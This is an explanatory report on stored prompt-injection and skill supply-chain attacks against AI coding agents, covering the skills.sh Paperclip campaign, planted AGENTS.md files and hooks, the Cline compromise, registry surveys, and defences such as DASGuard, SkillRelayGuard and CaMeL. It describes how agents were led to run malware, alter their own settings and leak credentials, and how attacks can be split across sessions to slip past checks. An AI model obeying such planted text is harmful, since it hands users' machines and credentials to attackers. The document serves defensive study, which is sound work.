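A later campaign on another registry, skills.sh, got many more installs. In *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, Zenity Labs describes how an attacker copied the code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published it under a similar name. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh on 5 July 2026 and were harmless at first. On 11 July, after they had gathered installs, the attacker added malicious instructions.

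The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. The harmful commands were in a separate setup guide, which the agent would open only if it needed to install Paperclip. These commands downloaded a program that collected credentials from the machine and sent them to the attacker.

The attacker also published two related packages on PyPI, the public library of Python code. Security researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed up for three weeks, until Zenity found them while testing a large batch of skills in a contained environment. GitHub and Vercel, which runs skills.sh, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but copies may remain on other sites and on users' machines.

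The skills had 1.7 million installs between them, and several had close to 300,000 each. If many users installed the whole set, the number of separate installations could be nearer to 300,000 than 1.7 million, and some of those may have been repeats. Zenity observed the theft working in its own tests but doesn't know how many people it affected. The skill itself could persist, as could the attacker's access through stolen credentials, but Zenity reports no change to agents' memory.

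Attackers have continued to publish such skills. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports findings that the security company Acronis published in November.

### Planted settings and instruction files

In the ChainDrop campaign of August 2026, attackers used agents' settings to run malware. According to Fogel's *ChainDrop* (2026), they stole developers' credentials and used them to compromise more packages and repositories. In some repositories, they added a Claude Code hook that runs when a session starts and a VS Code task that runs when someone opens the folder. The malware could then start without the victim installing a package.

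This attack targeted real projects, and the planted settings stayed in the repository. But hooks bypass the model, so the attackers didn't need to deceive the agent. Tenable points out that developers who review code for its business logic may overlook a changed settings file. Antivirus programs can miss such files too. Google Cloud describes a malicious task file, planted in a supposed coding challenge, that security engines didn't detect for several days.

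An attack reported in October 2026 did rely on deceiving the agent. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes an AGENTS.md file that the company Forever Security found on a customer's computer. The file was disguised as engineering guidelines and was meant to make Codex install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped the attack. Nobody knows how the file got there, although a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without asking the user.

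Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there. In Forever's tests, Codex changed its own settings and then ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would run the attacker's command. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute for the malicious package.

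The researchers wrote a similar file for Claude Code that redirected the agent's requests to a server they controlled. This worked about half the time and exposed the user's login token. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* attributes the token theft to the original file, but Help Net Security attributes it to the researchers' version. According to TechRadar, the companies have nothing to patch, because the agents are designed to follow these files.

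If a website did plant the original file, this was a real attempt to carry out most of a compound chain, from a web page to a workspace file to the settings that control later sessions.

### The Cline compromise

The best-documented attack to reach real users through an agent began in the project behind Cline, an open-source coding tool. In December 2025, Cline's developers set up an agent, running on Claude, to sort the problem reports that people post on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could write a report, and the agent could run commands. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, describes how an attacker could exploit this:

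1. Instructions in a report's title lead the agent to run the attacker's code.
2. That code replaces files in a build cache, a store of files that the project's automated processes share.
3. The nightly release process loads the altered files, which gives the attacker access to the credentials for publishing Cline.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and published it on 9 February after the developers failed to act. The developers then removed the agent within 30 minutes but deleted the wrong npm credential. On 17 February, someone used the credential that still worked to publish an altered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw on the user's machine.

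The altered version was available for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a post by grith.ai, reports about 4,000 downloads, although one machine can account for several. Cline's developers found no malicious code in the release and no theft of user data. The known harm was that people got an agent with broad access to their computers without asking for it.

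The evidence for the first steps is weaker. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have stolen the credential but doesn't trace the actual theft. The AI Incident Database lists a report that calls the cache attack "suspected", and quotes Khan as saying he tested the flaw only on a copy of the project. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an outside investigation, concludes that another person found Khan's test before he published it and used the same method to steal the credentials.

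If that is correct, the Cline case was a multi-stage attack that began with prompt injection and had real victims. It wasn't a cross-session stored prompt injection, because no later agent had to read the attacker's text. The sorting agent ran in a temporary environment, and the attack persisted through the altered cache, the stolen credential and finally the installed program, so disabling the agent's memory wouldn't have prevented it.

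Cline's developers have removed the sorting agent and stopped using the cache in any process that handles publishing credentials. They also replaced the long-lived npm credential with a system that ties each release to a specific build.

### What registry surveys count

Surveys of skill registries often report that a large share of skills are unsafe, but most of these surveys count vulnerable skills, which have a weakness someone could exploit, rather than malicious ones, which were built to do harm. A skill that reads web pages for a user may be vulnerable to prompt injection even if its author was honest and careful.

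Li and colleagues cite two of the largest surveys. In January 2026, Liu et al. (in a different paper from *CompoSkill*) scanned 42,447 skills and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. They looked for 14 patterns in four categories: prompt injection, data theft, gaining extra privileges and supply-chain risks. AIR, which ran the replaced-content experiment, scanned 142,836 skills and found that 17,822 of them, with 6.7 million installs in total, refer to outside instructions that there is no good reason to trust.

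For its ToxicSkills report, Snyk scanned 3,984 skills with a tool that combines fixed rules and several models, and people then reviewed hundreds of the skills. *ClawdPwned* assessed 2,556 skills against a standard list of security risks for language models. Unit 42 also cites an estimate by the security company Bitdefender from the first weeks after OpenClaw's release.

| Survey | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
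|---|---|---|---|
| Liu et al. | 42,447 | Any vulnerability | 26.1% |
| AIR | 142,836 | Reference to untrusted outside instructions | 12.5% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Any security flaw | 36.8% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | At least one critical flaw | 13.4% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | Likely malicious | 1.9% |
| Bitdefender | Not given | Malicious | About 17% |

Snyk found 1,467 skills with some kind of flaw, including carelessly exposed access keys. Reviewers confirmed that 76 skills were malicious, and the scanner detected prompt injection in only 2.6% of skills. Snyk's headline confuses these categories by reporting prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads.

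That 2.6% was the lowest rate among Snyk's eight categories, but Li and colleagues write that injection patterns were the most common class of vulnerability in the survey by Liu et al. The rankings probably differ because the two surveys define injection differently. Snyk looked for hidden or deceptive instructions and counted skills that read outside content separately, at 17.7%.

Snyk's figures also allow a rough estimate of how often skills with a risky design are malicious. The scanner found that about 116 ClawHub skills (2.9%) let an outside address control what the agent does. About 16 of the 76 confirmed malicious skills (21%) did so, which means around one in seven skills with this weakness was confirmed malicious. Among skills that read outside content in general, the share was about one in seventeen. The true shares could be higher because nobody reviewed every skill by hand.

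Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from 1.9% to about 17%. The agreement between Snyk and *ClawdPwned* is weaker evidence than it seems, because both list skills by some of the same publishers. A single account can upload 677 malicious skills, so the percentage also depends heavily on whether researchers collect their sample before or after the registry removes them.

Older surveys may also not reflect today's registries. According to Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, skills.sh now lists more than a million skills. Popularity isn't a reliable sign of safety either. In February, Snyk's scanner found no critical problems in the site's top 100 skills, but on 11 July a malicious Paperclip skill was eighth on the skills.sh trending list.

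### Gaps in the record

Investigators are better at finding malware than poisoned memory, because a scanner can recognise malicious code and a reviewer can test it, while a false fact in a memory file contains no code to check. All 76 skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious contained malicious code.

The lack of known victims is therefore only weak evidence that attackers don't poison memories. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says attackers aren't using the technique widely yet and most examples come from researchers. That fits the public cases, but he would have the same difficulty detecting any unreported ones.

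The public cases are also a selective sample. Li and colleagues included only incidents whose discoverers had published a technical account, which leaves out anything a company investigated privately. Of their seven incidents, only the ClawHub and July campaigns were attacks by criminals. The rest were demonstrations by researchers or flaws they reported. None of the seven involved a poisoned memory file, although Li and colleagues treat memory poisoning as a separate threat.

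Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell protection against these attacks, and alarming findings help them sell it. Snyk announced scanner support for skills in the same post as its survey results. Zenity (2026) reported finding dozens of malicious skills when it launched a service that detects them. This incentive is a reason to distrust headline totals, but less of a reason to doubt the individual cases. Zenity published file fingerprints and a dated history of the July attack, which other researchers can check. Cline's account is credible because its developers had nothing to gain by admitting that they ignored a warning for more than five weeks and then deleted the wrong credential.

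## Defences and recovery

A defender can interrupt a stored injection when the agent installs a package, writes to storage, reads the stored text back or acts on it. Controls at the first two points keep hostile text out of storage. Those at the last two have to work every time the agent retrieves the text, but they also cover text stored before monitoring began.

### Signed and pinned skills

To sign a skill, the publisher computes a fingerprint of its files and signs the fingerprint with a private key. The harness checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed a file since. With pinning, the harness records the fingerprint of the version the user approved and refuses any other version until the user approves it.

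Maloyan and Namiot describe the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, a proposal that applies both ideas to MCP tools. A cryptographic identity prevents impostors from publishing under a trusted name, and fixed versions prevent a provider from changing a tool after approval. Each tool must also request its permissions explicitly.

Pinning a skill to a fixed version would address the weakness that Li and colleagues found, in which one approval still applies after the skill's author rewrites its instructions. In the July 2026 campaign on skills.sh, pinning would have protected users who installed the first, harmless versions of the skills, but anyone who installed them after the attacker's change would have pinned the malware.

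A signature shows who published a package but doesn't show their intent. The account that uploaded 677 malicious skills to ClawHub could have signed all of them. A signature made with a stolen key is also valid, so the harness can't distinguish a compromised publisher from an honest one.

The fingerprint covers only the files in the package. AIR's experimental skill stayed the same while the web page it linked to changed, so it would have passed both checks. Signing also doesn't stop CompoSkill's chains, in which every skill was harmless by itself.

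### DASGuard: checking text before it is stored

Tan and colleagues built their defence, DASGuard, around the rule that an agent may use untrusted text as data, but that text must not become a future instruction or determine the target of a risky action unless the user clearly allows it. "DAS" stands for "detect, attribute, sanitize".

DASGuard examines each file operation and tool call before it takes effect. If the agent wants to edit a file, the harness first applies the edit to a separate copy, and DASGuard scans the passages that changed. It looks for text that would control the agent's behaviour and gives each passage *s* the score

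*D*(*s*) = max{*R*(*s*), *E*(*s*), *M*(*s*)}

where *R* measures how well the passage matches fixed rules, *E* how close its meaning is to known examples of control text, and *M* how well it matches passages that DASGuard flagged earlier. Because the score is the maximum, one strong signal is enough. Signals of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1 give a score of 0.8, whereas their average would be about 0.37. DASGuard also joins nearby fragments that form an instruction only when read together.

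For each suspicious passage, DASGuard then works out where the text came from, where it is going, what it would do there and whether the user authorised it. It treats the user's words and the system prompt as trusted. It labels workspace content "clean" if that content doesn't overlap with an earlier finding, and labels everything else "untrusted". To count as authorisation, the user's request has to match the specific action and target, so general permission to edit files isn't enough.

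The result determines what happens to the operation:

- If unauthorised control text would change a protected store, such as memory or a policy file, or trigger an external action, DASGuard blocks the operation.
- If the user authorised the text, DASGuard leaves it alone.
- If high-risk text from an untrusted source would go anywhere else, DASGuard removes it, quotes it as data or marks it as unverified, and the harness saves the cleaned copy.

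If the agent in the forum example tries to copy a stranger's rule into AGENTS.md, DASGuard should block the write because the text came from a tool response, its destination is an instruction file and the developer never asked for the change. If the agent quoted the same text in a report on possible fixes, DASGuard could treat it as data and allow it.

### How well DASGuard works

On ClawTrojan, the benchmark of multi-step attacks, DASGuard reduced the share of malicious steps that succeeded against GPT-5.4 from 95.5% to 15.8%, and the share of chains in which every malicious step succeeded from 89.1% to 5.9%. Tan and colleagues also tested detectors, prompt-formatting methods and other action checks. An adaptation of a system called CaMeL let 74.3% of malicious steps succeed, and the rest all let at least 88.7% succeed.

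Most of DASGuard's advantage comes from labelling text by its source. Without these labels, 92.7% of malicious steps succeeded, no better than with the ordinary detectors. Removing the record of earlier findings instead raised the rate only to 20.1%.

DASGuard was weakest against falsified documents, where 29.0% of malicious steps still succeeded, compared with 11–15% for the other kinds of harm. This may be because a false statement doesn't have to contain an instruction. The success rates exclude cases where DASGuard stopped the main harm but left unsafe text in the workspace, so a blocked attack can still require cleanup.

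DASGuard wrongly interfered with 13.0% of clean steps, compared with 1.1% when the agent had no defence. The test included only 92 clean steps, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. Some of the clean tasks were deliberately borderline, which may make the rate higher than in ordinary work. A company whose agents perform thousands of steps a day would need a much larger test before relying on this figure.

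Tan and colleagues did not test DASGuard against attackers who know how it works. They expect such an attacker might use specialised language, spread an instruction across many files or imitate the conventions of a trusted workspace. DASGuard also needs a harness that can label sources and intercept writes, so it may not work with a closed memory service that stores summaries on its own.

### Holding memories for confirmation

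A harness can also quarantine a proposed memory by storing it where no session will load it until the user approves it. This would protect against summaries that the harness saves automatically, as long as the quarantine covers them as well as memories saved through the agent's own memory tool.

Users can't check every memory, so the harness needs a risk score to decide which ones to hold for review. DASGuard's score combines the detector's findings and the current context with evidence about a passage's source, destination and authorisation. Tan and colleagues list asking for confirmation as a possible response, and suggest that a real product could send borderline cases to the user. The DASGuard policy they describe only blocks, cleans or preserves text, so their results don't show how well people would judge the held entries.

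The earlier results on approval prompts are a reason for caution. If 13 of every 100 clean steps triggered an approval prompt, users would soon click "approve" out of habit. The prompt should therefore show the source as well as the proposed memory. "Your Zelle limit is $10,000" looks like a useful note, but a user would be more suspicious of "from an email by an unknown sender: your Zelle limit is $10,000".

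### SkillRelayGuard: provenance and a second opinion

Liao and colleagues designed SkillRelayGuard for the two-session attacks in SkillRelayBench. It records which skills influenced a saved file, reminds the agent of this when it opens the file, and has a second model review important operations.

**Attribution.** During the first session, SkillRelayGuard collects the user's task, the skill files the agent read, the tool calls with their results, and the changes to saved files. When the session ends, a separate language model looks for links between skills and files. For each link, it must cite a requirement in the skill, a tool record showing that the agent carried it out, and the matching content in the file. Ordinary software checks that the cited material exists. SkillRelayGuard then stores the record, with a fingerprint of the file, where the agent can't write. The record doesn't classify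 the skill as malicious or the file as correct.

When an agent opens the file in a later session, SkillRelayGuard finds the record for that version. It adds the original task, the skills involved and the evidence to the agent's context, with a notice that the file may serve as material for the agent's task but can't extend what the user has authorised. In the customer support example, this context would show that the "pending" upload came from a skill's reference guide. But it arrives only after the tool call finishes, so it can't stop a single command that both reads the file and sends it somewhere.

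Before the agent performs an operation through one of the monitored interfaces, a second model receives the user's current task, the exact request and the relevant original materials. It checks whether the user authorised the operation, whether the data is suitable for the recipient and whether the materials support the important claims. If possible, it uses copies that SkillRelayGuard saved before the work began, because otherwise it would be checking a poisoned status list's false statuses against the same list. It then recommends what to do, with reasons and suggested changes.

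In one test, the reviewer recommended holding back release notes that claimed no validation problems remained. The agent went back to the original records, marked a pending release as pending again and restored an unresolved accessibility review.

### Why the agent may overrule the reviewer

The agent can't skip the review, but it can then revise its request, abandon it or confirm it unchanged, even if the reviewer recommended stopping. A revised request needs another review, and a confirmation applies only to the request the reviewer examined.

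Liao and colleagues chose this design because a reviewer that wrongly blocks a legitimate operation can leave the user's task unfinished. The agent has more information about the task and can often correct a poisoned file, whereas a block would only stop the operation. However, the agent makes the final decision, and the attack may already have influenced it. An agent that accepts a false authorisation might also dismiss the reviewer's objection as a misunderstanding.

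A stricter version could take the final decision away from the agent for a few operations, such as payments and uploads to new addresses, and remain advisory for the rest. Liao and colleagues didn't test this version.

### SkillRelayGuard's results

The researchers tested one model with each of three harnesses, on the same 270 attack cases.

| Harness and model | Attack success, without and with guard | Attack chain success, without and with guard | Both user tasks completed, without and with guard |
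|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-Codex | 77.4% → 17.4% | 61.1% → 17.0% | 85.6% → 90.4% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini-3.6-Flash | 75.9% → 13.7% | 60.7% → 11.5% | 75.9% → 88.5% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 55.2% → 1.5% | 42.6% → 1.5% | 77.4% → 83.7% |
| Overall | 69.5% → 10.9% | 54.8% → 10.0% | 79.6% → 87.5% |

GPT-5.4 reviewed the operations in all three settings, so the large remaining difference between Claude Code and Codex CLI may come partly from how readily each agent follows the reviewer's advice. However, Sonnet 4.6 also resisted more attacks without the guard.

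The rise in completed tasks is surprising for a security measure. Liao and colleagues argue that poisoned files harm the user's work as well as security, so correcting them helps both. That is plausible, but every case in the comparison contained an attack, so the test doesn't show how often the reviewer would delay or spoil ordinary work.

In a further test with Codex CLI, the researchers turned off each part of the defence:

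| Defence | Attack success | Both user tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 85.6% |
| Context at the read only | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Review before the action only | 25.9% | 95.2% |
| Both | 17.4% | 90.4% |

In SkillRelayGuard, telling the agent where a file came from did little by itself, and the review accounted for most of the improvement. Source labels were essential in the DASGuard results, but DASGuard uses them to enforce a decision, while SkillRelayGuard only passes the information to the agent. The review-only test doesn't show how well a review would work without provenance, because the reviewer still had access to the provenance records.

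SkillRelayGuard used an average of 27,300 tokens per case, or 4.3% of the total. Its share of the running time was much larger, at 91.5 seconds of an average 227.8-second run (40.2%). This adds about two-thirds to the 136.3 seconds that the rest of the run takes. The delay may be acceptable for a report that an agent prepares overnight, but someone waiting for an answer would notice it.

Liao and colleagues report no test against attackers who knew about the defence. They reused the original attacks, which were not designed to deceive the reviewer. A better-informed attacker could address false evidence to the reviewer, or send data through a script that bypasses the monitored interfaces. Adaptive attacks broke most of the defences tested in *The Attacker Moves Second*, so 10.9% is probably too low an estimate for a determined attacker.

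### Narrow permissions and the Rule of Two

Limits on the agent's actions can work even if nobody recognises the injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that ordinary software check every tool call against the user's authorisation. It also recommends requiring human approval for payments, credential use, data exports, access changes and destructive operations. Asking for approval only for these actions interrupts users less often than asking before every command.

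A network limit restricts which addresses the agent and its scripts can contact. It would stop the forum chain's upload if the attacker's server weren't a permitted address. But the attacker may be able to use a permitted service, for example by having the agent post the keys in a public GitHub comment. A network limit also doesn't protect against a planted false fact.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits combinations of abilities. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of the following:

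- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three without a new session, the rule calls for supervision, such as human approval. This makes sense for an ordinary injection, because stealing data usually requires hostile text, data worth stealing and a way to send it out.

A stored injection can get around the rule by splitting these abilities between sessions. Suppose the first session of the forum chain runs on an isolated copy of the project without the access keys. The agent reads the forum and installs the skill, using the first and third abilities. In the second session, it reads the keys and contacts outside servers but visits no untrusted page. Each session appears to follow the rule, although the chain uses all three abilities.

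To apply the rule correctly, the harness has to treat the new skill as untrustworthy input in the second session, which requires a record of where the skill came from. A fresh context isn't enough if the agent then loads the old files.

### CaMeL: keeping untrusted data out of the plan

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, which separates the choice of steps from the data those steps process. One model reads the user's request and writes a small program before it has seen any outside content. A second model, which can't use tools, reads the outside content and extracts the values the program needs. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks it against a policy before every tool call.

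Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise a sales file and save the summary. The program has steps to read the file, summarise it and save the result. A comment in the file may contain an instruction to email a stranger, but the program has no email step and the model that reads the comment can't add one.

CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so an attacker gains nothing by making the comment look harmless. The comment may still affect the summary, though. CaMeL also has difficulty with tasks whose steps can't be known in advance, such as following a project's setup guide. Maloyan and Namiot report that it solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security.

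If the planning model treats AGENTS.md or saved memories as part of the user's request, a rule planted there can change the program the model writes. To work across sessions, the defence would have to keep source labels on stored text and let only the model without tools read untrusted memories.

Tan and colleagues adapted CaMeL's data-flow and permission checks to their workspace. With these checks in place, 74.3% of malicious steps succeeded overall, as did 90.2% of those meant to disclose information. Because the checks were adapted, these results are weak evidence about the original design, but they suggest that developers can't simply add such checks to an existing agent and expect the same protection.

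### What the latest system cards show

Developers also train models to ignore injections and publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a comparison from July that shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts on a benchmark of indirect injections.

| Model | Attacker succeeded within 15 attempts |
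|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Single injection attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. That rate is low, but a public page can reach many agents. An equally effective injection on a page read by 10,000 agents would succeed against about 20 of them.

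Results depend heavily on the tools and safeguards around the model. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. In a similar test reported in VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, attempts against the earlier Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. With safeguards on and extended reasoning off, no attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 in any of the 129 environments either. Even when no attack succeeds in 129 scenarios, the true failure rate in similar ones could still be about 2%.

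Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. It also says Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic released two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's tests have sometimes been narrow. VentureBeat reports that the tests in GPT-5.5's system card covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services.

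The security company Gray Swan, which tracks risks in models from many developers, produced the figures for Google's newest models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives the chance of compromise across 15 attacks as 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with the Claude models close behind. Some open-weight models did far worse. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan also ran the July benchmark, but the two tests may use different attacks, so a difference as small as 2.0% versus 2.3% means little.

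These figures show that a hostile page is now much less likely to take over the strongest agents immediately. None is described as measuring an injection that enters storage in one session and acts in another, and they don't show what an automatic memory system keeps after the agent has ignored the page. The newest models may also be better at ignoring stored text, but a single-session test can't establish that.

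### Why deleting the skill may not be enough

Removing the skill or package that started an attack may leave most of the damage in place. In Cisco's demonstration, for example, deleting the npm package would not have undone its changes to memory and settings.

A software update may not undo an attack's changes either. VS Code version 1.104 is an exception. It required all users to enable automatic approval again, which would also have turned the setting off wherever an injection had enabled it.

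The *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is still useful for recovery. It recommends restoring systems from clean backups, replacing compromised files and changing passwords, but it predates today's agents and has no procedure for their skills or memories. Tan and colleagues leave recovery after a successful attack to future work, and Liao and colleagues don't test it. The steps below therefore apply general security practice to the known attacks, and no experiment has measured how well they work for agents.

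The first step is to stop the agent, including its scheduled runs, and disconnect it from the network. Otherwise it may write the hostile text back while someone is removing it. Before changing anything, the investigator should copy the stores and logs, because they may be the only evidence of when the attack began. The investigator can then check each place where the attack might remain:

| Store | What to inspect | Example of what can remain |
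|---|---|---|
| Skills | Every file in each folder, including scripts, reference guides and skills the agent wrote itself | A harmful setup guide beside a normal SKILL.md |
| Memory | Indexes, detailed notes, search databases and summaries held by a cloud service | Later copies of an injection whose first entry is gone |
| Instruction files | AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and SOUL.md in all projects and personal folders | A planted rule in the Downloads folder |
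| Settings | Automatic approval, hooks, trusted folders, MCP servers and editor tasks | A hook that adds text to every prompt |
| Workspace files | Summaries, pending actions, status records, databases and recent code | A false status that a later report will repeat |
| The wider system | Command-line configuration, scheduled jobs, installed programs, build caches and shared repositories | A command that turns automatic memory back on |

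The compromised agent shouldn't do this inspection, because reading the planted text could activate the attack again. A plain text editor or a database viewer is safer. If a second agent has to help with a large store, it should have no network access, no credentials and no permission to write.

SkillRelayGuard's provenance records link a skill to the files it influenced, so an investigator could start with a malicious skill and find the files to check. However, these records cover only sessions after the guard's installation, and a text search won't find a memory that the agent has reworded.

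### Restoring a clean snapshot

A snapshot is a copy of the stores at a particular time. The right snapshot to restore is one taken before the hostile text entered, which may be long before anyone noticed a problem. Suppose a poisoned memory enters on 1 March, stays inactive until 20 March and is discovered on 22 March. The agent worked normally on 15 March, but a snapshot from that day contains the attack. If the company keeps snapshots for only two weeks, it has no clean one left by the time it discovers the attack.

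The user should restore all the affected stores to the same clean state before restarting the agent. If someone restores the memory but leaves the old settings, a planted hook may put the injected text back at the start of the next session. A snapshot of the computer doesn't include memories stored in a cloud service, so the user has to check or clear those separately.

Restoring an old snapshot also removes legitimate work done since it was taken. People can restore the documents they need after reading them, but they shouldn't copy back the whole memory store. Retyping the few necessary preferences is safer. If no snapshot is clearly clean, the alternative is to reinstall the agent, get its skills from trusted sources and start with an empty memory.

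Afterwards, someone can repeat the task that revealed the attack, using dummy credentials and no network connection. A normal result is reassuring but doesn't prove that the store is clean, because a different request may trigger another planted rule.

### When to replace credentials

The owner should replace every credential that the attacker's code or the manipulated agent could have read, even without proof of theft. These include passwords, access keys, login tokens and the permissions that connected services have granted to the agent. Replacement may be unnecessary if the attack only planted a false fact and the logs show that no unknown code ran and the agent opened no secrets. If the logs are incomplete, it is safer to assume that the attacker has the credentials.

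Defenders need to immediately revoke any credentials they know or suspect were stolen, using a machine other than the compromised one. They shouldn't put the new credentials on that machine until it is clean, because the same hook or skill could steal those too.

The owner also has to confirm that the old credentials no longer work, since it is easy to revoke the wrong one, as Cline's developers did.
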